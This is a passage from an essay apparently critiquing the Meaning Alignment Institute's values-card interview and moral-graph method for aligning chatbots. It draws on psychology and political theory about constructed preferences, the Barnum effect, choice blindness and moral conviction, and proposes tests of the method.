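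In October 2023 the institute hoped to collect values from people around the world on 100 questions instead of three, and estimated that participants and computing would cost $50,000. It planned to train a version of ChatGPT on the results and test whether people preferred it. The following year, Klingefjord and colleagues still did not know whether the interview would work in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. They said they were already training a model on a new, larger graph and would soon know whether people liked using the model.

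That larger graph was probably synthetic. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Research Applications* page lists a "large-scale synthetic moral graph" for training an open-source model, which suggests that a language model would produce most of the values and arrows. In *Wise AI*, a grant proposal on the funding site Manifund, Klingefjord likewise planned to generate synthetic data, train a model on it and have crowd workers evaluate the model. He raised $5,550, of which Ryan Lowe gave $5,000. The grant's final report gives no results, but says that other sources had funded the project and refers readers to the institute's newsletter.

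A synthetic graph could be useful for training, but it wouldn't show whether other people's values converge the way the 500 Americans' values seemed to. The institute's later work has moved towards larger questions. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), for example, proposes aligning AI and institutions together. As of October 2026, no independent team appears to have repeated the trial, and the global version with human participants doesn't seem to have taken place.

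## The view that the interview creates the values it records

Few people have wondered what ChatGPT should consider when a girl asks it about an abortion. If someone has no settled answer, the interviewing chatbot's questions may help produce one. The chatbot picks out some of what they say, suggests wording for it and shows them a finished card. A critic can accept that the person sincerely agrees with the card and still doubt that they held the value before the interview.

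Psychologists have long had the same doubt about preferences. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic borrows a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Similarly, people might perceive their values imperfectly, know them directly, or form them when asked. Slovic thinks the research mostly supports the third possibility, at least for choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar.

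### Two questions, two preferences

The research began with *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), in which Lichtenstein and Slovic asked 173 male students to choose between imaginary bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two bets had almost the same average payoff. After about an hour of other work, the students imagined that they owned each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

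Someone who prefers the safer of two bets shouldn't ask a higher price for the riskier one. But across six pairs, 127 of the students (73%) later did so for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. They had rated these preferences as strongly as the ones that matched their prices, so they weren't just indifferent between the bets.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet by starting with the amount they could win, then lowering it to allow for the risk. They usually don't lower it enough. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, so the chances of winning matter more to them. The form of the question therefore changes what people attend to. This is a difficulty for a method that defines a value by what a person attends to, because a different question might have led to a different card.

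Slovic describes a similar result for clean air, which people care about more than casino chips. Irwin and colleagues had people compare cleaner air with a better computer, and 41% chose the cleaner air but put a higher cash value on the computer. An interviewer would conclude that these people cared more about the air if she asked only for a choice, and more about the computer if she asked only for a price.

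In their last experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic gave 14 students long individual instructions and let them play the bets for money, but the reversals continued. They also published part of an interview with a student who had three times chosen a near-certain 400 points over a less likely 1,600. Each time he priced the near-certain bet at 400 points, but he priced the other at 500, 650 and 550. When the interviewer asked whether he was satisfied with his prices and choices, he said, "Yeah."

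The researchers interviewed 11 of the 14 and pressed them to remove the inconsistency. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more gave in only when the interviewer explained how someone could keep trading bets with them and take their points without ever playing a bet. Two refused to change anything and insisted their answers reflected how they really felt.

The six who changed quickly may have spotted a mistake or may have wanted to please the interviewer, and their new answers would look the same either way. The same uncertainty arises when someone accepts a values card after several rounds of friendly questions.

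These experiments don't prove that the students had no preferences. Slovic reports later work in which overpricing of the riskier bet explained nearly two-thirds of the reversals. People who knew what they wanted but were bad at pricing it could also produce this pattern, though Slovic warns against assuming that the choice is the true preference and the price the error. Economists eventually eliminated the reversals in experimental markets where people repeated the task, received feedback and lost a lot of money for being inconsistent. Those people may have discovered what they had wanted all along or just learned to be consistent.

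Edelman's better reply is that his interviewer asks about habits. The students had never seen these bets, whereas someone who has spent years looking for chances to be honest with friends doesn't need to invent that policy when an interviewer asks about it. This reply works well for a long interview that finds several real occasions, but less well for the trial, where people took a median of 15 minutes to do everything and could describe someone they admired if they had no story of their own.

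### Recognising yourself in somebody else's description

Most participants said their cards represented them well, including 95% of those asked about merged cards. But people can recognise themselves in a description that wasn't based on them.

Forer, in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), tested this on his introductory psychology class. He gave 39 students a personality test he had designed, which asked about things like the hobbies and secret hopes of their ideal person. A week later each student received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, mostly from a newsstand astrology book. To keep the students from noticing, Forer used a quiz as an excuse to seat them two places apart.

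The students rated how well the sketch revealed their personality from 0 to 5, and 34 of the 39 gave it a 4 or 5. Dickson and Kelly put the average at 4.3 in *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment*, their review of the research that followed. Students accepted about ten of the 13 statements as true of themselves. All but one agreed that they tended to be self-critical, but only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were pretty unrealistic.

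The trick still works. Wegbreit (2025) reports in *Time to Write Off Handwriting Analysis of Personality* that psychology students believed a fake profile supposedly based on their handwriting.

Forer's explanation was that the statements were true of almost everybody. The students couldn't see this because they didn't know how well the sketch would fit their classmates. A values card could have the same problem. Plenty of parents who would never have come up with "Igniting Curiosity" would be happy to call it theirs. Klingefjord and colleagues mention as an advantage that they can adjust how specific the cards are, so that the values carry over to new situations. But a person's agreement with a more general card reveals less about that person.

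One result of the study could support this view. Participants saw six cards and picked the ones they thought were wise for their question, but some of the cards came from people who had discussed a different question. Participants picked cards from their own question 38.2% of the times they saw them, and cards from other questions 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that values generalise. A critic could say that the cards are so vague that one written about the Capitol riot applies equally well to a question about homework.

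Neither conclusion is safe, because the software chose the six cards for their similarity to the participant's own, which probably excluded most of the cards that would have looked out of place. Participants passed over more than 60% of the cards they saw, which is evidence against the idea that they would approve of anything. But they were judging what would be wise for ChatGPT, not whether a card described them.

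Forer also found that students' ratings of the test had no significant relationship to how many statements they accepted. The student most critical of the sketch accepted only five statements and rated the sketch 2, but still rated the test 4. So a participant in the trial might feel well represented by the institute's process without having checked the card carefully.

He also concluded that people are easier to fool when they judge a whole description than when they judge each statement separately. The chatbot in the published interview asked about the card as a whole, but it could have asked the participant to mark each line as true, false or uncertain, with a line or two from a stranger's card mixed in.

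Forer's students got a sketch that ignored everything they had written, while a values card starts from what the person said. His experiment therefore shows only that a high rate of agreement is weak evidence that the cards are right, and gives no reason to think they are wrong.

### Arguing for the opposite of what you said

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) found in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* that people can defend positions they have just rejected. A participant's ability to explain a card may therefore not show that they understand and hold the value on it.

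They asked people in a Swedish park to rate, on a nine-point scale, how far they agreed with statements about general moral principles or about current issues. Corbyn reports in *People Can Be Tricked into Reversing Their Opinions on Morality* that the experiment had 160 volunteers and 12 statements. One statement, which Foster quotes in a blog post, was that governments should be forbidden to monitor email and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

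The researchers then used a magic trick with the paper form to reverse each participant's position on two of the statements before going back over the answers with them. Someone who had wanted to forbid surveillance could now find an answer in favour of it on their own form.

Most of the reversals went unnoticed, and 69% of participants missed at least one of their two. Many also argued coherently and unequivocally for the view they had opposed a few minutes earlier.

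People who will defend the reverse of their own answer could probably also defend a values card that was only slightly wrong. If a chatbot recorded concern for a baby as concern for religious rules, the person might sincerely agree and give a sensible explanation. The mistake could also last. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, describe earlier experiments in which researchers secretly swapped the option a person had chosen for the one they had turned down. People often invented reasons for the choice they hadn't made, and seconds later they even liked that option more.

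Edelman could argue that the Swedish result supports his approach. The survey asked for opinions on moral and political questions, which are close to what he calls ideological commitments. If people don't know their own opinions on surveillance well enough to notice a reversal, it may be better to ask about something they know better, such as what they look for when a friend confides in them. Some people also resist views attributed to them. Nearly a third of the Swedish participants noticed both changes, and the Christian participant objected to her card as soon as she saw that it covered other religions.

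His reply depends on people noticing changes to their values more easily than changes to their opinions. Researchers could test this by secretly altering one line of each participant's card and asking the participant to explain that line. If participants caught most of the altered lines, their approval of unaltered cards would be much more convincing.

### When a language model chooses the words

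In the experiments on bets and surveys, people gave their own answers before anyone tampered with them. But in the interview, GPT-4 helped form the answer by deciding which remark to follow up, summarising each reply and writing the card.

The chatbot's influence is easy to see in the published interview. The Christian participant's last two answers before she saw her card largely repeated phrases from the chatbot's questions, such as "open up new possibilities". The chatbot also began six of its ten replies by thanking her, and it is harder to tell someone that they have misunderstood you when they keep thanking you for your thoughtfulness.

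She may have meant what she said, and people often borrow phrases from whoever is talking to them. A human interviewer would influence her too, but different interviewers would probably influence people in different ways, and much of this would cancel out over 500 interviews. GPT-4 interviewed everyone, so any tendency it had could affect all the cards in the same way.

That could make people seem to agree more than they do. Suppose the model tends to describe what people say in terms of autonomy and personal growth. A mother who wants her daughter to leave a bad boyfriend and a man who wants the government to leave him alone might both get cards about making informed choices. The software would then rate the cards as similar and might merge them. The 500 people may have produced only 85 distinct values partly because the same model wrote their cards.

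The model wrote the stories, so it had influence over the ranking as well as the cards. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this bias and suggest eventually replacing the stories with real accounts, taken from participants' conversations, of how values changed. This would help, although someone would still have to decide which accounts to show. They discuss model bias only in connection with the stories, but the wording of the cards deserves the same caution.

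Everyone in the trial talked to the same chatbot, so the results can't show how much difference the chatbot made. To find out, the institute could randomly assign participants to interviewers with different habits. One might summarise in general terms, and another might repeat the participant's own phrases. A third might give a deliberately wrong summary halfway through, to see how many people corrected it. If the cards varied more with the interviewer than with the participant, the critics would be largely right.

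### Whether making a value rules out finding it

Taylor thinks that putting a value into words partly shapes it, but that some words are still more faithful to it than others. He would therefore not accept that an interview must either discover a value or invent one.

For example, a man might say for years that he stopped visiting his brother to keep the peace, then one day admit that he was ashamed of his brother. The new description changes how he feels about the visits he missed, and perhaps what he does next, so it has partly created his present attitude. But it is also more accurate than the old one, because it explains why he never phoned either.

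By this standard, a card can be faithful even if nobody could have written it before the interview. It should make sense of what the person already felt and did, and they should be able to reject it if it doesn't. This seems much more realistic than copying a finished value from somebody's mind.

But Taylor's account doesn't make a person's agreement any more reliable. The man might have been equally satisfied with "keeping the peace" if he had seen it on a well-designed card. It also matters that he found the better description himself, by struggling with an uncomfortable thought, while a participant in the trial only had to approve fluent text from a model.

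Slovic doesn't think constructed preferences are a reason to stop asking people what they want. He quotes a proposal for surveys about the environment whose designers would work "as architects, working to build a defensible expression of value", rather than as archaeologists. He also discusses the philosopher Douglas MacLean, who argued that if a doctor's explanation of treatments helps to create a patient's preference, the doctor should be aware of this and avoid dominating the patient.

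The chatbot could follow the same advice by offering three quite different cards from the same conversation, instead of one, and asking what each leaves out. The Christian participant might have seen one card about obeying God, one about the baby and one about not deciding out of fear. She would then have had to choose between them, and the result would have depended less on which remark the model happened to pick.

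The institute's more practical answer is that participants could edit their cards until they were satisfied. Forer's students had no such chance to correct obvious errors. Editing is less effective against subtle errors, because people only correct what they notice. Rewriting a polished paragraph also takes more effort than accepting it, which matters especially when participants are doing a short paid study. It would help to know how many participants changed their cards, and whether they changed the meaning or just a word or two.

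Klingefjord and colleagues also report that participants came out with a clearer idea of what was important to them. People may value that clarity whatever its source, but it doesn't help to decide between the two views, since a person would probably feel clearer after either finding an old value or forming a new one. Forer's students were also impressed, with 38 of the 39 giving his test a 4 or 5 before they learned that they had all received the same first statement.

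### Tests that could settle it

The critics and the institute would expect different results from some fairly cheap experiments.

In the simplest test, participants would pick their own card from a group of five. If 100 participants all guessed at random, about 20 would be right, and the chance of 30 or more being right would be only about 1%.

The other four cards would have to be plausible. A devout Christian could easily pick out "Religious Adherence" from four cards about homework, so all five should come from people who discussed the same question and gave similar first answers. Participants also shouldn't have seen their card before, or they could remember it. This would be easy to arrange because the trial's software already drafts a card before showing the participant anything.

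If participants did no better than chance, the cards would be little better than Forer's horoscopes. If most succeeded, the cards would at least contain something particular to the person or the conversation. But a value the chatbot had just created would also pass this test, since the participant would recognise it from the interview.

Repeating the interview would address that problem. A few weeks later, the same people would discuss the same question with a different interviewer, ideally a different model or a human, who would begin with a different kind of follow-up question. Judges would then compare the cards without knowing which person each came from. Two cards from one person should be clearly more alike than two cards from different people who gave the same first answer. If they aren't, a card's content probably depends more on how the conversation went than on the person interviewed.

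The second interviewer shouldn't mention the first card or ask people to recall it. Three weeks after Forer's demonstration, eight of the 16 students who had given the sketch a perfect 5 and were still in class remembered giving it a lower mark, apparently to save face.

A changed card wouldn't always mean the interview had failed. Klingefjord and colleagues think people's values change productively as they face new situations, and the first interview might have taught them something. But such changes should be fairly rare over a few weeks, and people should be able to say what prompted them. If half the participants had a new value every month and couldn't explain why, it would be hard to believe the interview had found what they really cared about.

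A harder test would use the cards to predict what people do. Edelman suggested in 2021 that attentional policies might show up in purchase or click data, and that a person's reputation could be evidence too. If everybody admires a woman's wit, she is probably looking for witty things to say. So a researcher could interview parents about discipline, then ask each parent's partner or friend, who hadn't seen the parent's card, how that parent handled the last few arguments over homework.

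The card would need to predict a parent's behaviour better than the parent's first answer did. If "take the computer away" predicted a father's behaviour better, the interview would have produced a more flattering but less accurate description of him. It would be best to test the card on arguments that took place before the interview, because a father who has just told a chatbot that he values curiosity may spend the next week trying to live up to it. His card would then appear to predict behaviour that it had caused.

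The last test is to reverse the direction of change in the stories. For example, 100 people could read the original story about discipline and curiosity, while another 100 read an equally persuasive one in which the narrator moves the other way. A separate group could first check that the two stories are equally well written.

If 70% of the first group thought the narrator had become wiser and only 20% of the second group did, the arrow would reflect a real judgement about the two values. If 70% of both groups thought so, readers would have been responding to a good story about personal growth, and the arrow's direction would have depended on which story GPT-4 wrote. This test would require many more people for each pair than the original trial had, but a dozen of the 100 arrows, chosen at random, would be enough to show whether the problem was serious.

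## The view that ideological commitments are values too

Even if the cards passed all of those tests, so that people recognised their own card among five and got much the same one a few weeks later, the cards could still misreport people by leaving something out. The interviewer steers participants away from convictions about how society should be ordered, which some people care about more than almost anything else. A card that recorded a nineteenth-century abolitionist's kindness to her neighbours might be accurate, but it would omit her opposition to slavery, which anyone who knew her would expect it to include.

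### Convictions people regard as their own

Psychologists who study moral conviction classify political opinions by why people hold them. Novak and Skitka (2025), in *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction*, imagine people who want marijuana to be legal for different reasons. One enjoys using it, another goes along with what has become normal, and a third sees legalization as a matter of right and wrong. Only the third has a moral conviction. The answer seems as obvious to her as 2 + 2 = 4, and she is less tolerant than the others of people who disagree.

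All three might give an interviewer the same slogan. The interviewer has good reason to look beneath it in the first two cases, but the third person's slogan may already be close to what matters to her. Skitka, Hanson and colleagues note in *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (2021) that people see their moral convictions as true for everyone. Such convictions closely resemble what Edelman called a social vision, so his definition may exclude the opinions people hold most seriously.

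Klingefjord and colleagues note that people can pick up an ideology through peer pressure, but moral convictions seem to resist such pressure. In an experiment that Novak and Skitka describe, students gave their opinions on torturing suspected terrorists at least a day before joining an online discussion. Each student then learned that everybody else in the group took a different position, and had to state their own. Students with stronger moral convictions about torture gave in less, even after the researchers controlled for other measures of how strong their opinions were. This doesn't show where the convictions came from. Someone could absorb an opinion from her parents, but if she still defends it at thirty against everyone she knows, it has become her own.

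Novak and Skitka wanted to know whether moral convictions express who people are or which group they belong to. In their first study, 320 American students gave their opinions on same-sex marriage, carrying concealed guns and the death penalty. On a five-point scale, they rated how far each opinion reflected their sense of right and wrong. They also rated how far it reflected ideas such as "my true self", and how far it reflected concerns such as their reputation or their wish to avoid rejection.

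The more students linked an opinion to their personal identity, the more they held it as a moral conviction. The standardised coefficient was between 0.61 and 0.63 on all three issues, where 0 would mean no relationship. For group identity, it was 0.03 or less once the researchers controlled for personal identity. They found the same pattern in two other studies, one of which included people in India.

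These are correlations, and some of the relationship may come from the wording. One of the personal identity items was "my internal guiding principles", which sounds like a question about moral conviction. On average, the students didn't see these opinions as a large part of themselves, with ratings for personal identity between 2.4 and 2.8 out of 5. So the study supports the critics only about some people's political opinions.

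Asking people about their own meaningful choices doesn't always lead them away from politics, which is a problem for the theory. Klingefjord and colleagues describe a meaningful choice as one that people see as bound up with their character or identity. Colin Kaepernick, the American football player, sat or knelt during the national anthem in 2016 because, he said, the country oppressed Black people. This was his own choice and clearly a meaningful one, but if an interviewer had asked what he was attending to, he would presumably have talked about police violence.

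Some convictions would even fit the definition of a value. A campaigner against abortion might look for pregnant women who would perhaps keep the baby if they had help, and for chances to speak up for the unborn. If she considers this part of living well, these are constitutive attentional policies. Unlike the honesty of Edelman's man who hoped to save democracy, they don't depend on a chain of hypotheses, because she would speak up even if nobody listened. A campaigner for abortion rights could have an equally good values card, and the two cards would conflict.

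### When a fair process isn't enough

People are usually more willing to accept a decision they dislike if they had a chance to speak and felt respected. Novak and Skitka report that this effect is weak or absent when people have a strong moral conviction about the outcome. So if participants became less satisfied once a chatbot used the moral graph, as the institute expects, those with the strongest convictions might be the first to withdraw their approval.

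Convictions also affect how people treat each other. Bauman and Helzer (2023), in *Interpersonal Consequences of Moral Judgments about Others*, describe an experiment in which students expected to meet another student who was strongly pro-choice. They entered a room where a bag and jacket lay on one chair, and the experimenter asked them to take a second chair from a stack and sit down while he looked for the missing student. He then measured the distance between the two chairs.

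Pro-life students sat further from a pro-choice stranger the more they saw abortion as a moral issue, while pro-choice students sat closer. Other researchers repeated the experiment with a pro-life stranger and found similar effects. In surveys, people with strong moral convictions were less comfortable even with a shopkeeper or doctor who disagreed with them.

The cards in the institute's trial left out the kind of fact that made these students move their chairs, so the respect participants gained for one another might not survive learning such facts. Edelman might say the omission is intentional, since it lets people appreciate a stranger's concern for good mentors before finding out how the stranger votes.

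### Values people refuse to trade

Klingefjord and colleagues think that two sides in a real conflict can often agree on a third value that balances their concerns. But people may refuse to balance some things. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls a value sacred when a community thinks it wrong even to compare it with ordinary goods such as money. In one of his experiments, people read about a hospital director who had to choose between paying for a boy's life-saving transplant and spending the money on the hospital's other needs. They thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he saved the boy.

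The interviewer's opening question asks what ChatGPT should consider, but a participant who regards unborn life as sacred may think a decent adviser would have nothing to consider.

The anthropologist Scott Atran has studied such refusals in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. In 2007, he, Jeremy Ginges and colleagues reported an experiment in which about 600 Israeli settlers each read one of three versions of an imaginary peace deal. In the basic version, Israel gave up land. The second version added a large sum of money for Israel, and the third instead added a symbolic concession by the Palestinians over something they held sacred. The researchers ran similar experiments with Palestinian refugees and students. Among people who regarded the disputed issue as sacred, the money increased support for violent opposition to the deal, while the symbolic concession reduced it.

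This is partly encouraging for Edelman and his colleagues, because it suggests that enemies may respond to something other than a better bargain. But the concession was about the sacred things themselves. A Palestinian would find it much easier to accept a card about a settler's wish for a safe home for his children, but that card would leave out the one thing the settler refused to trade away.

*Democracy and moral conflict* has an example closer to the trial. Some American pharmacists refuse to dispense the morning-after pill because they believe it ends a human life. They argue that customers can go to another pharmacist. Their critics reply that the pill works better the sooner a woman takes it, so a refusal could seriously harm her. Both sides might endorse a card about helping people without acting against one's conscience, but agreeing on it wouldn't settle who has to hand over the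 pill.

### What follows from the definition

Klingefjord and colleagues say that value conflicts are "often illusory", mainly because one of the things in conflict isn't really a value. The institute was more cautious in *OpenAI x DFT*, calling disagreement about values "at least partly" an illusion.

Some of this is true because of how they use the word "values". Suppose a caterer decides that anything a guest is allergic to isn't food, then announces that none of his guests has a food allergy. His definition makes this true whoever the guests are. It would be more interesting if every guest found something good to eat among the remaining dishes, because that might not have happened.

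The claim that value conflicts are illusory combines both kinds of statement:

| Claim | Could the trial have shown it to be false? |
|---|---|
| A clash between a value and a slogan isn't a clash of values | No, because the definition excludes slogans |
| People who start with slogans can reach a card they accept | Yes, but nearly everyone reached a card |
| The card records what led the person to the slogan | Yes, but nobody checked |
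| People from opposing parties can judge the same value wiser than their own | Yes, and the institute found cases of this among the pairs GPT-4 selected |
| People who agree on a card also agree on how ChatGPT should reply | Yes, but the institute didn't ask |

The trial did find something, since Republicans could have ended up with cards that Democrats consistently rejected, or participants could have split evenly on most of the stories. But the results don't show how often real-world disputes are illusory, because the institute didn't start with a set of disputes and count how many disappeared.

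It could do this by recruiting 100 people who want ChatGPT to talk the girl out of an abortion and 100 who don't. Both groups would rate the same ten replies, go through the interview, look at the winning cards, then rate the replies again. If their ratings moved much closer together, the dispute would have been at least partly an illusion. If both groups endorsed the same card but their ratings stayed as far apart as before, the card was probably too general to reveal the conflict.

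### Agreeing on reasons or on conclusions

The institute also guessed that respondents to the World Values Survey might agree much more about science and faith if they gave their reasons.

This is plausible for some ideological commitments. A man who wants more faith might be thinking of the people from church who sat with him when his wife was dying. A woman who wants more science might be thinking of the vaccine that protected her children. Each could easily appreciate the other's reason. But the man might also meet someone who wants more faith because she believes unbelievers go to hell, and find that they agree about very little.

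The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that societies often depend on people not debating the reasons behind their positions. He describes "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people accept the same outcome for different reasons. Some want to protect an endangered species because they think humans have duties to nature. Others want a stable ecosystem, or hope the species will one day provide a medicine. They can all support the same law without deciding who is right or giving up a deep belief. They might never pass it if they had to agree on their reasons first.

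Klingefjord and colleagues describe a similar agreement between two opponents of hierarchy, one who cares about the powerless and one who cares about efficiency.

Sunstein also noticed the reverse problem, that people may agree on a general principle but not on what it requires. Almost everyone thinks murder is wrong, for example, but people disagree about whether abortion is murder. Values cards are more specific than "murder is wrong", but they can still produce this kind of agreement. Two people could both want ChatGPT to help the girl think about the consequences of her decision, but have different consequences in mind.

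Researchers could test the institute's guess without repeating the whole survey. They could ask a few hundred people whether they agree with the statement about science and faith, and why. They would then write each reason on a card without the person's answer and ask everyone which cards they endorse. The institute would be right if people endorsed cards from the other side much more often than the survey answers suggest. If people often rejected cards from their own side, asking for reasons would also have revealed disagreements that the survey hid.

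### Keeping conflict in politics

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe would object to looking for common ground. She thinks politics always involves conflicts that discussion can't remove, and that expecting to find common ground makes it easier for powerful groups to present their own interests as everyone's. She wants opponents to fight openly as adversaries who accept each other's right to take part, not as enemies.

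Suppose a landlord and the tenants whose rent he wants to raise all go through the interview. They might all endorse a card about taking care of the place where people live. The landlord can endorse it and still raise the rent beyond what the tenants can afford. If a mediator congratulated them on sharing a value, the tenants could reasonably object that this doesn't address their dispute. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* describes moral convictions as a source of activism and social progress as well as dogmatism and intolerance. A process that sets these convictions aside could lose the benefits along with the harms.

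The institute's best reply is that it was asking what a chatbot should consider, not settling what the law should be. Two people who would vote differently on abortion can agree that a frightened girl needs someone to talk to without changing how they would vote. Edelman also thinks it makes sense for people to fight over how things should work, so he isn't trying to abolish politics.

This reply works for many of the questions people ask a chatbot, but not when the dispute is about the chatbot's answer. If the girl asks for the address of an abortion clinic, ChatGPT must either give it to her or withhold it. The participant who called abortion murder might feel about giving it as the pharmacists feel about the pill. The institute's hopes also extend beyond chatbots. Near the end of *OpenAI x DFT*, it suggests that people may be able to agree on "a wiser democracy and economy as well", which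 would involve laws and money.

### Who decides that somebody has to lose

In *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, the institute distinguishes between using democracy to find a wise outcome and using it to decide which group wins. It says its process is only for the first and should resist misuse by the powerful against the powerless or by a majority against a minority.

The institute expects fights over power to appear as cycles in the moral graph, because each group would claim that its own value was wiser and the arrows would point in both directions. The institute would then remove those arrows and the related votes, and leave the dispute to another method. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest voting, or separate models for different groups, as the other method.

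Cycles are a poor warning when one group is small. Suppose 15 people judge a story and three belong to a minority that would lose out. If the other 12 vote for their own side's value, the arrow has 80% support and there is no cycle. The institute's 2023 rule might have dropped this arrow, depending on what counts as a substantial minority, but the majority rule in the 2024 paper would keep it.

The warning also depends on people ignoring their instructions. The institute expects groups in a power struggle to push their own interests even though it has asked them to choose what is wise. Someone who sincerely follows the instructions won't help create a cycle, even if the result harms her.

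Cycles can also appear when nobody is fighting for power and everyone votes honestly for what they think is wisest. Suppose a third of voters rank three cards A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

The institute chose all three questions in the trial and treated each as having a wise answer, but people can also disagree about whether a question has one. *Democracy and moral conflict* describes the dispute over gay marriage. Supporters say the issue is equal treatment under the law and has nothing to do with whether homosexuality is moral, while many religious opponents think the state would be endorsing a grave evil. An organiser who asked both sides to look for a wise balance would be rejecting how each understands the question.

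When participants judge a story, they can currently answer yes, no or not sure. The institute could add a fourth answer, such as "Somebody has to lose here." If a fifth of participants, or most members of one religion, chose it, the institute would have a reason to stop, even without a cycle.

### Alice and Andrew

Charles Taylor's philosophy has also inspired an approach in which people discuss their disagreements. In the months after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017, staff from the University of Pennsylvania and Cairn University, an evangelical Christian school, invited students to talk about politics. They seated students with different views together at tables of four to ten, and facilitators encouraged the students to listen instead of arguing over facts. The students discussed which election issue mattered most to them, what made sense about each other's positions and what troubled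 them about their own.

An ethnographer observed the sessions and interviewed 38 of the students over the following weeks. The study draws on Taylor and on the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who wrote about how people understand others whose basic assumptions differ from their own.

Some students told Alice, a gay woman, that same-sex marriage was wrong. When she asked why, they cited the Bible. She didn't think this was much of a reason, and concluded that they simply didn't want her to be happy.

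Andrew (not Edelman's Andrew) was at the same table. He later told the ethnographer that he struggled with same-sex attraction himself, which he hadn't told Alice. He had grown tired of hearing what was right without knowing why, and had studied philosophy and ethics to find out. He believed he was made to flourish in a particular way, and advances in gay rights frustrated him because they made it harder to live that way.

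*Moral and religious convictions* distinguishes religious convictions, which rest on authority, from moral convictions, which people hold regardless of what authorities or their peers think. Andrew doesn't fit neatly into either category, because he accepted the Bible's authority only after questioning it. An interviewer who treated his first answer as a rule he had merely taken from others would have misjudged him, as Alice did.

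In one way, his interview is good evidence for Edelman's method. Questions about his own life brought out a concern that Alice could have understood much better than a reference to the Bible. But the concern explained his conviction about marriage rather than replacing it. A card could list chances to live in a way that honours God, and Alice might happily endorse it for him. If the card contained nothing else, she wouldn't learn that the same concern made him oppose her right to marry.

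At another table, two liberal students sat with three conservative Christians who had voted for Trump. One learned that the Christians had struggled to choose the lesser of two evils, as he had in the past, and said, "Their battle was the same as my battle." The other admitted he had "kind of hated" people like them. Afterwards he felt a little sad that they were losing things they valued, though he still supported abortion rights.

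The students' political views mostly stayed the same, but some students gained a reason to believe that their opponents were acting on a moral concern. The ethnographer argues that this can help people accept one another as fellow citizens. A dialogue may also reveal that someone is acting out of greed or racial resentment, but a values card is much less likely to, because the interviewer keeps looking for a motive that other people can relate to.

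This is a small study of students who chose to attend, with no comparison group, and Alice wasn't sure she wanted another such conversation. But it suggests that the interviewer could keep the person's conviction on the card, below the value and in their own words, with a sentence about how the two are connected. Alice would then have known both why Andrew believed what he did and what he wanted the law to be.

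## The view that preferences, votes or written rules serve better

Keeping Andrew's conviction on his card would make the card more complete, but also longer and harder to compare with other people's. Many economists and AI developers would rather record what people choose, let them vote on short statements, or write down rules. These methods take less effort and rely less on an interviewer's judgement.

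### What purchases have going for them

Edelman makes much of the case for preferences himself. His 2021 draft credits revealed preference with four strengths and asks how well attentional policies match each of them:

| Strength of revealed preference | Edelman's view of attentional policies | A possible difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Detail: choices reflect each person's situation and priorities | At least as good, since "honesty" is short for something more specific, such as heading off false impressions | A short interview may miss the details |
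| Tested priorities: choices reflect what people do in the end, as well as what they say | As good, because policies compete for attention | A participant may describe a policy that only their role model follows |
| Wide application: choices combine morality, prudence and whims in every part of life | As good | He would count only choices that express values |
| Simplicity: people who aren't eloquent can still choose, and others can check the record | Worse | People have to introspect and find words, and outsiders can't easily check the result |

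Edelman wasn't sure that anyone could solve the problem of simplicity. He suggested interactive experiences to help people introspect, and visualisations and cryptography to let outsiders audit the data. The chatbot interview has since solved part of the problem, because 97% of the trial's participants reached a card. But these participants take online studies for money and are presumably comfortable typing about themselves. The interview also uses a lot of computing. Klingefjord and colleagues estimate about 35,000 tokens (the short chunks of text that a language model processes and produces) per participant, while pol.is needs no language model.

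Edelman probably overstates how widely his approach applies. City officials deciding whether to cut a bus route need to know how many people ride it, including those who find nothing meaningful in riding it.

A purchase also shows how much someone gave up for it. If a woman drives forty minutes to a quiet restaurant, an observer can roughly estimate how much she values the quiet. Her values card might list the intimacy she looks for in a restaurant, but it wouldn't include how far she would drive for it.

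Collecting preferences is less neutral than it seems. In their 2025 paper on full-stack alignment, Edelman and colleagues point out that there are infinitely many pairs of options to ask people about, so a researcher has to pick a few. To find out whether someone has integrity, for example, a researcher might ask them to choose between telling the truth and being kind, or between keeping a promise and giving in to pressure. But a researcher who picks those questions already has a theory of what integrity is. This is a good reply to the claim that surveys or comparisons of chatbot replies assume nothing about values. It applies less to purchases, which people make without a researcher asking, though shops still decide what people can choose from.

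### Preferences with a commitment behind them

People who distrust raw purchases can still rely on preferences in some form. DesRoches proposes a middle position in *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics*, using the example of Joe, who, like Emmett, can afford either cake or fruit. Joe eats at a cafeteria whose owner, Carolyn, can influence what he picks by how she displays the food. She wants to choose the display that is best for him by his own standards.

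The philosopher Daniel Hausman suggests that if Joe cares about his health and regrets his sugar binges, he truly prefers fruit to cake. Infante and colleagues object that Joe may also care about small pleasures and spontaneity. He wants the cake when he sees it in the cafeteria but regrets eating it when he looks in the mirror, and they see no obvious reason to trust his regret over his earlier desire.

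DesRoches answers that Joe may have a value commitment to his health, meaning that he treats his health as a reason for action, feels positively about it, stays committed to it in different situations, and still approves of the commitment when he reflects on it. Joe can then base a plan for what he eats over time on this commitment. Choices that fit the plan express "values-based preferences".

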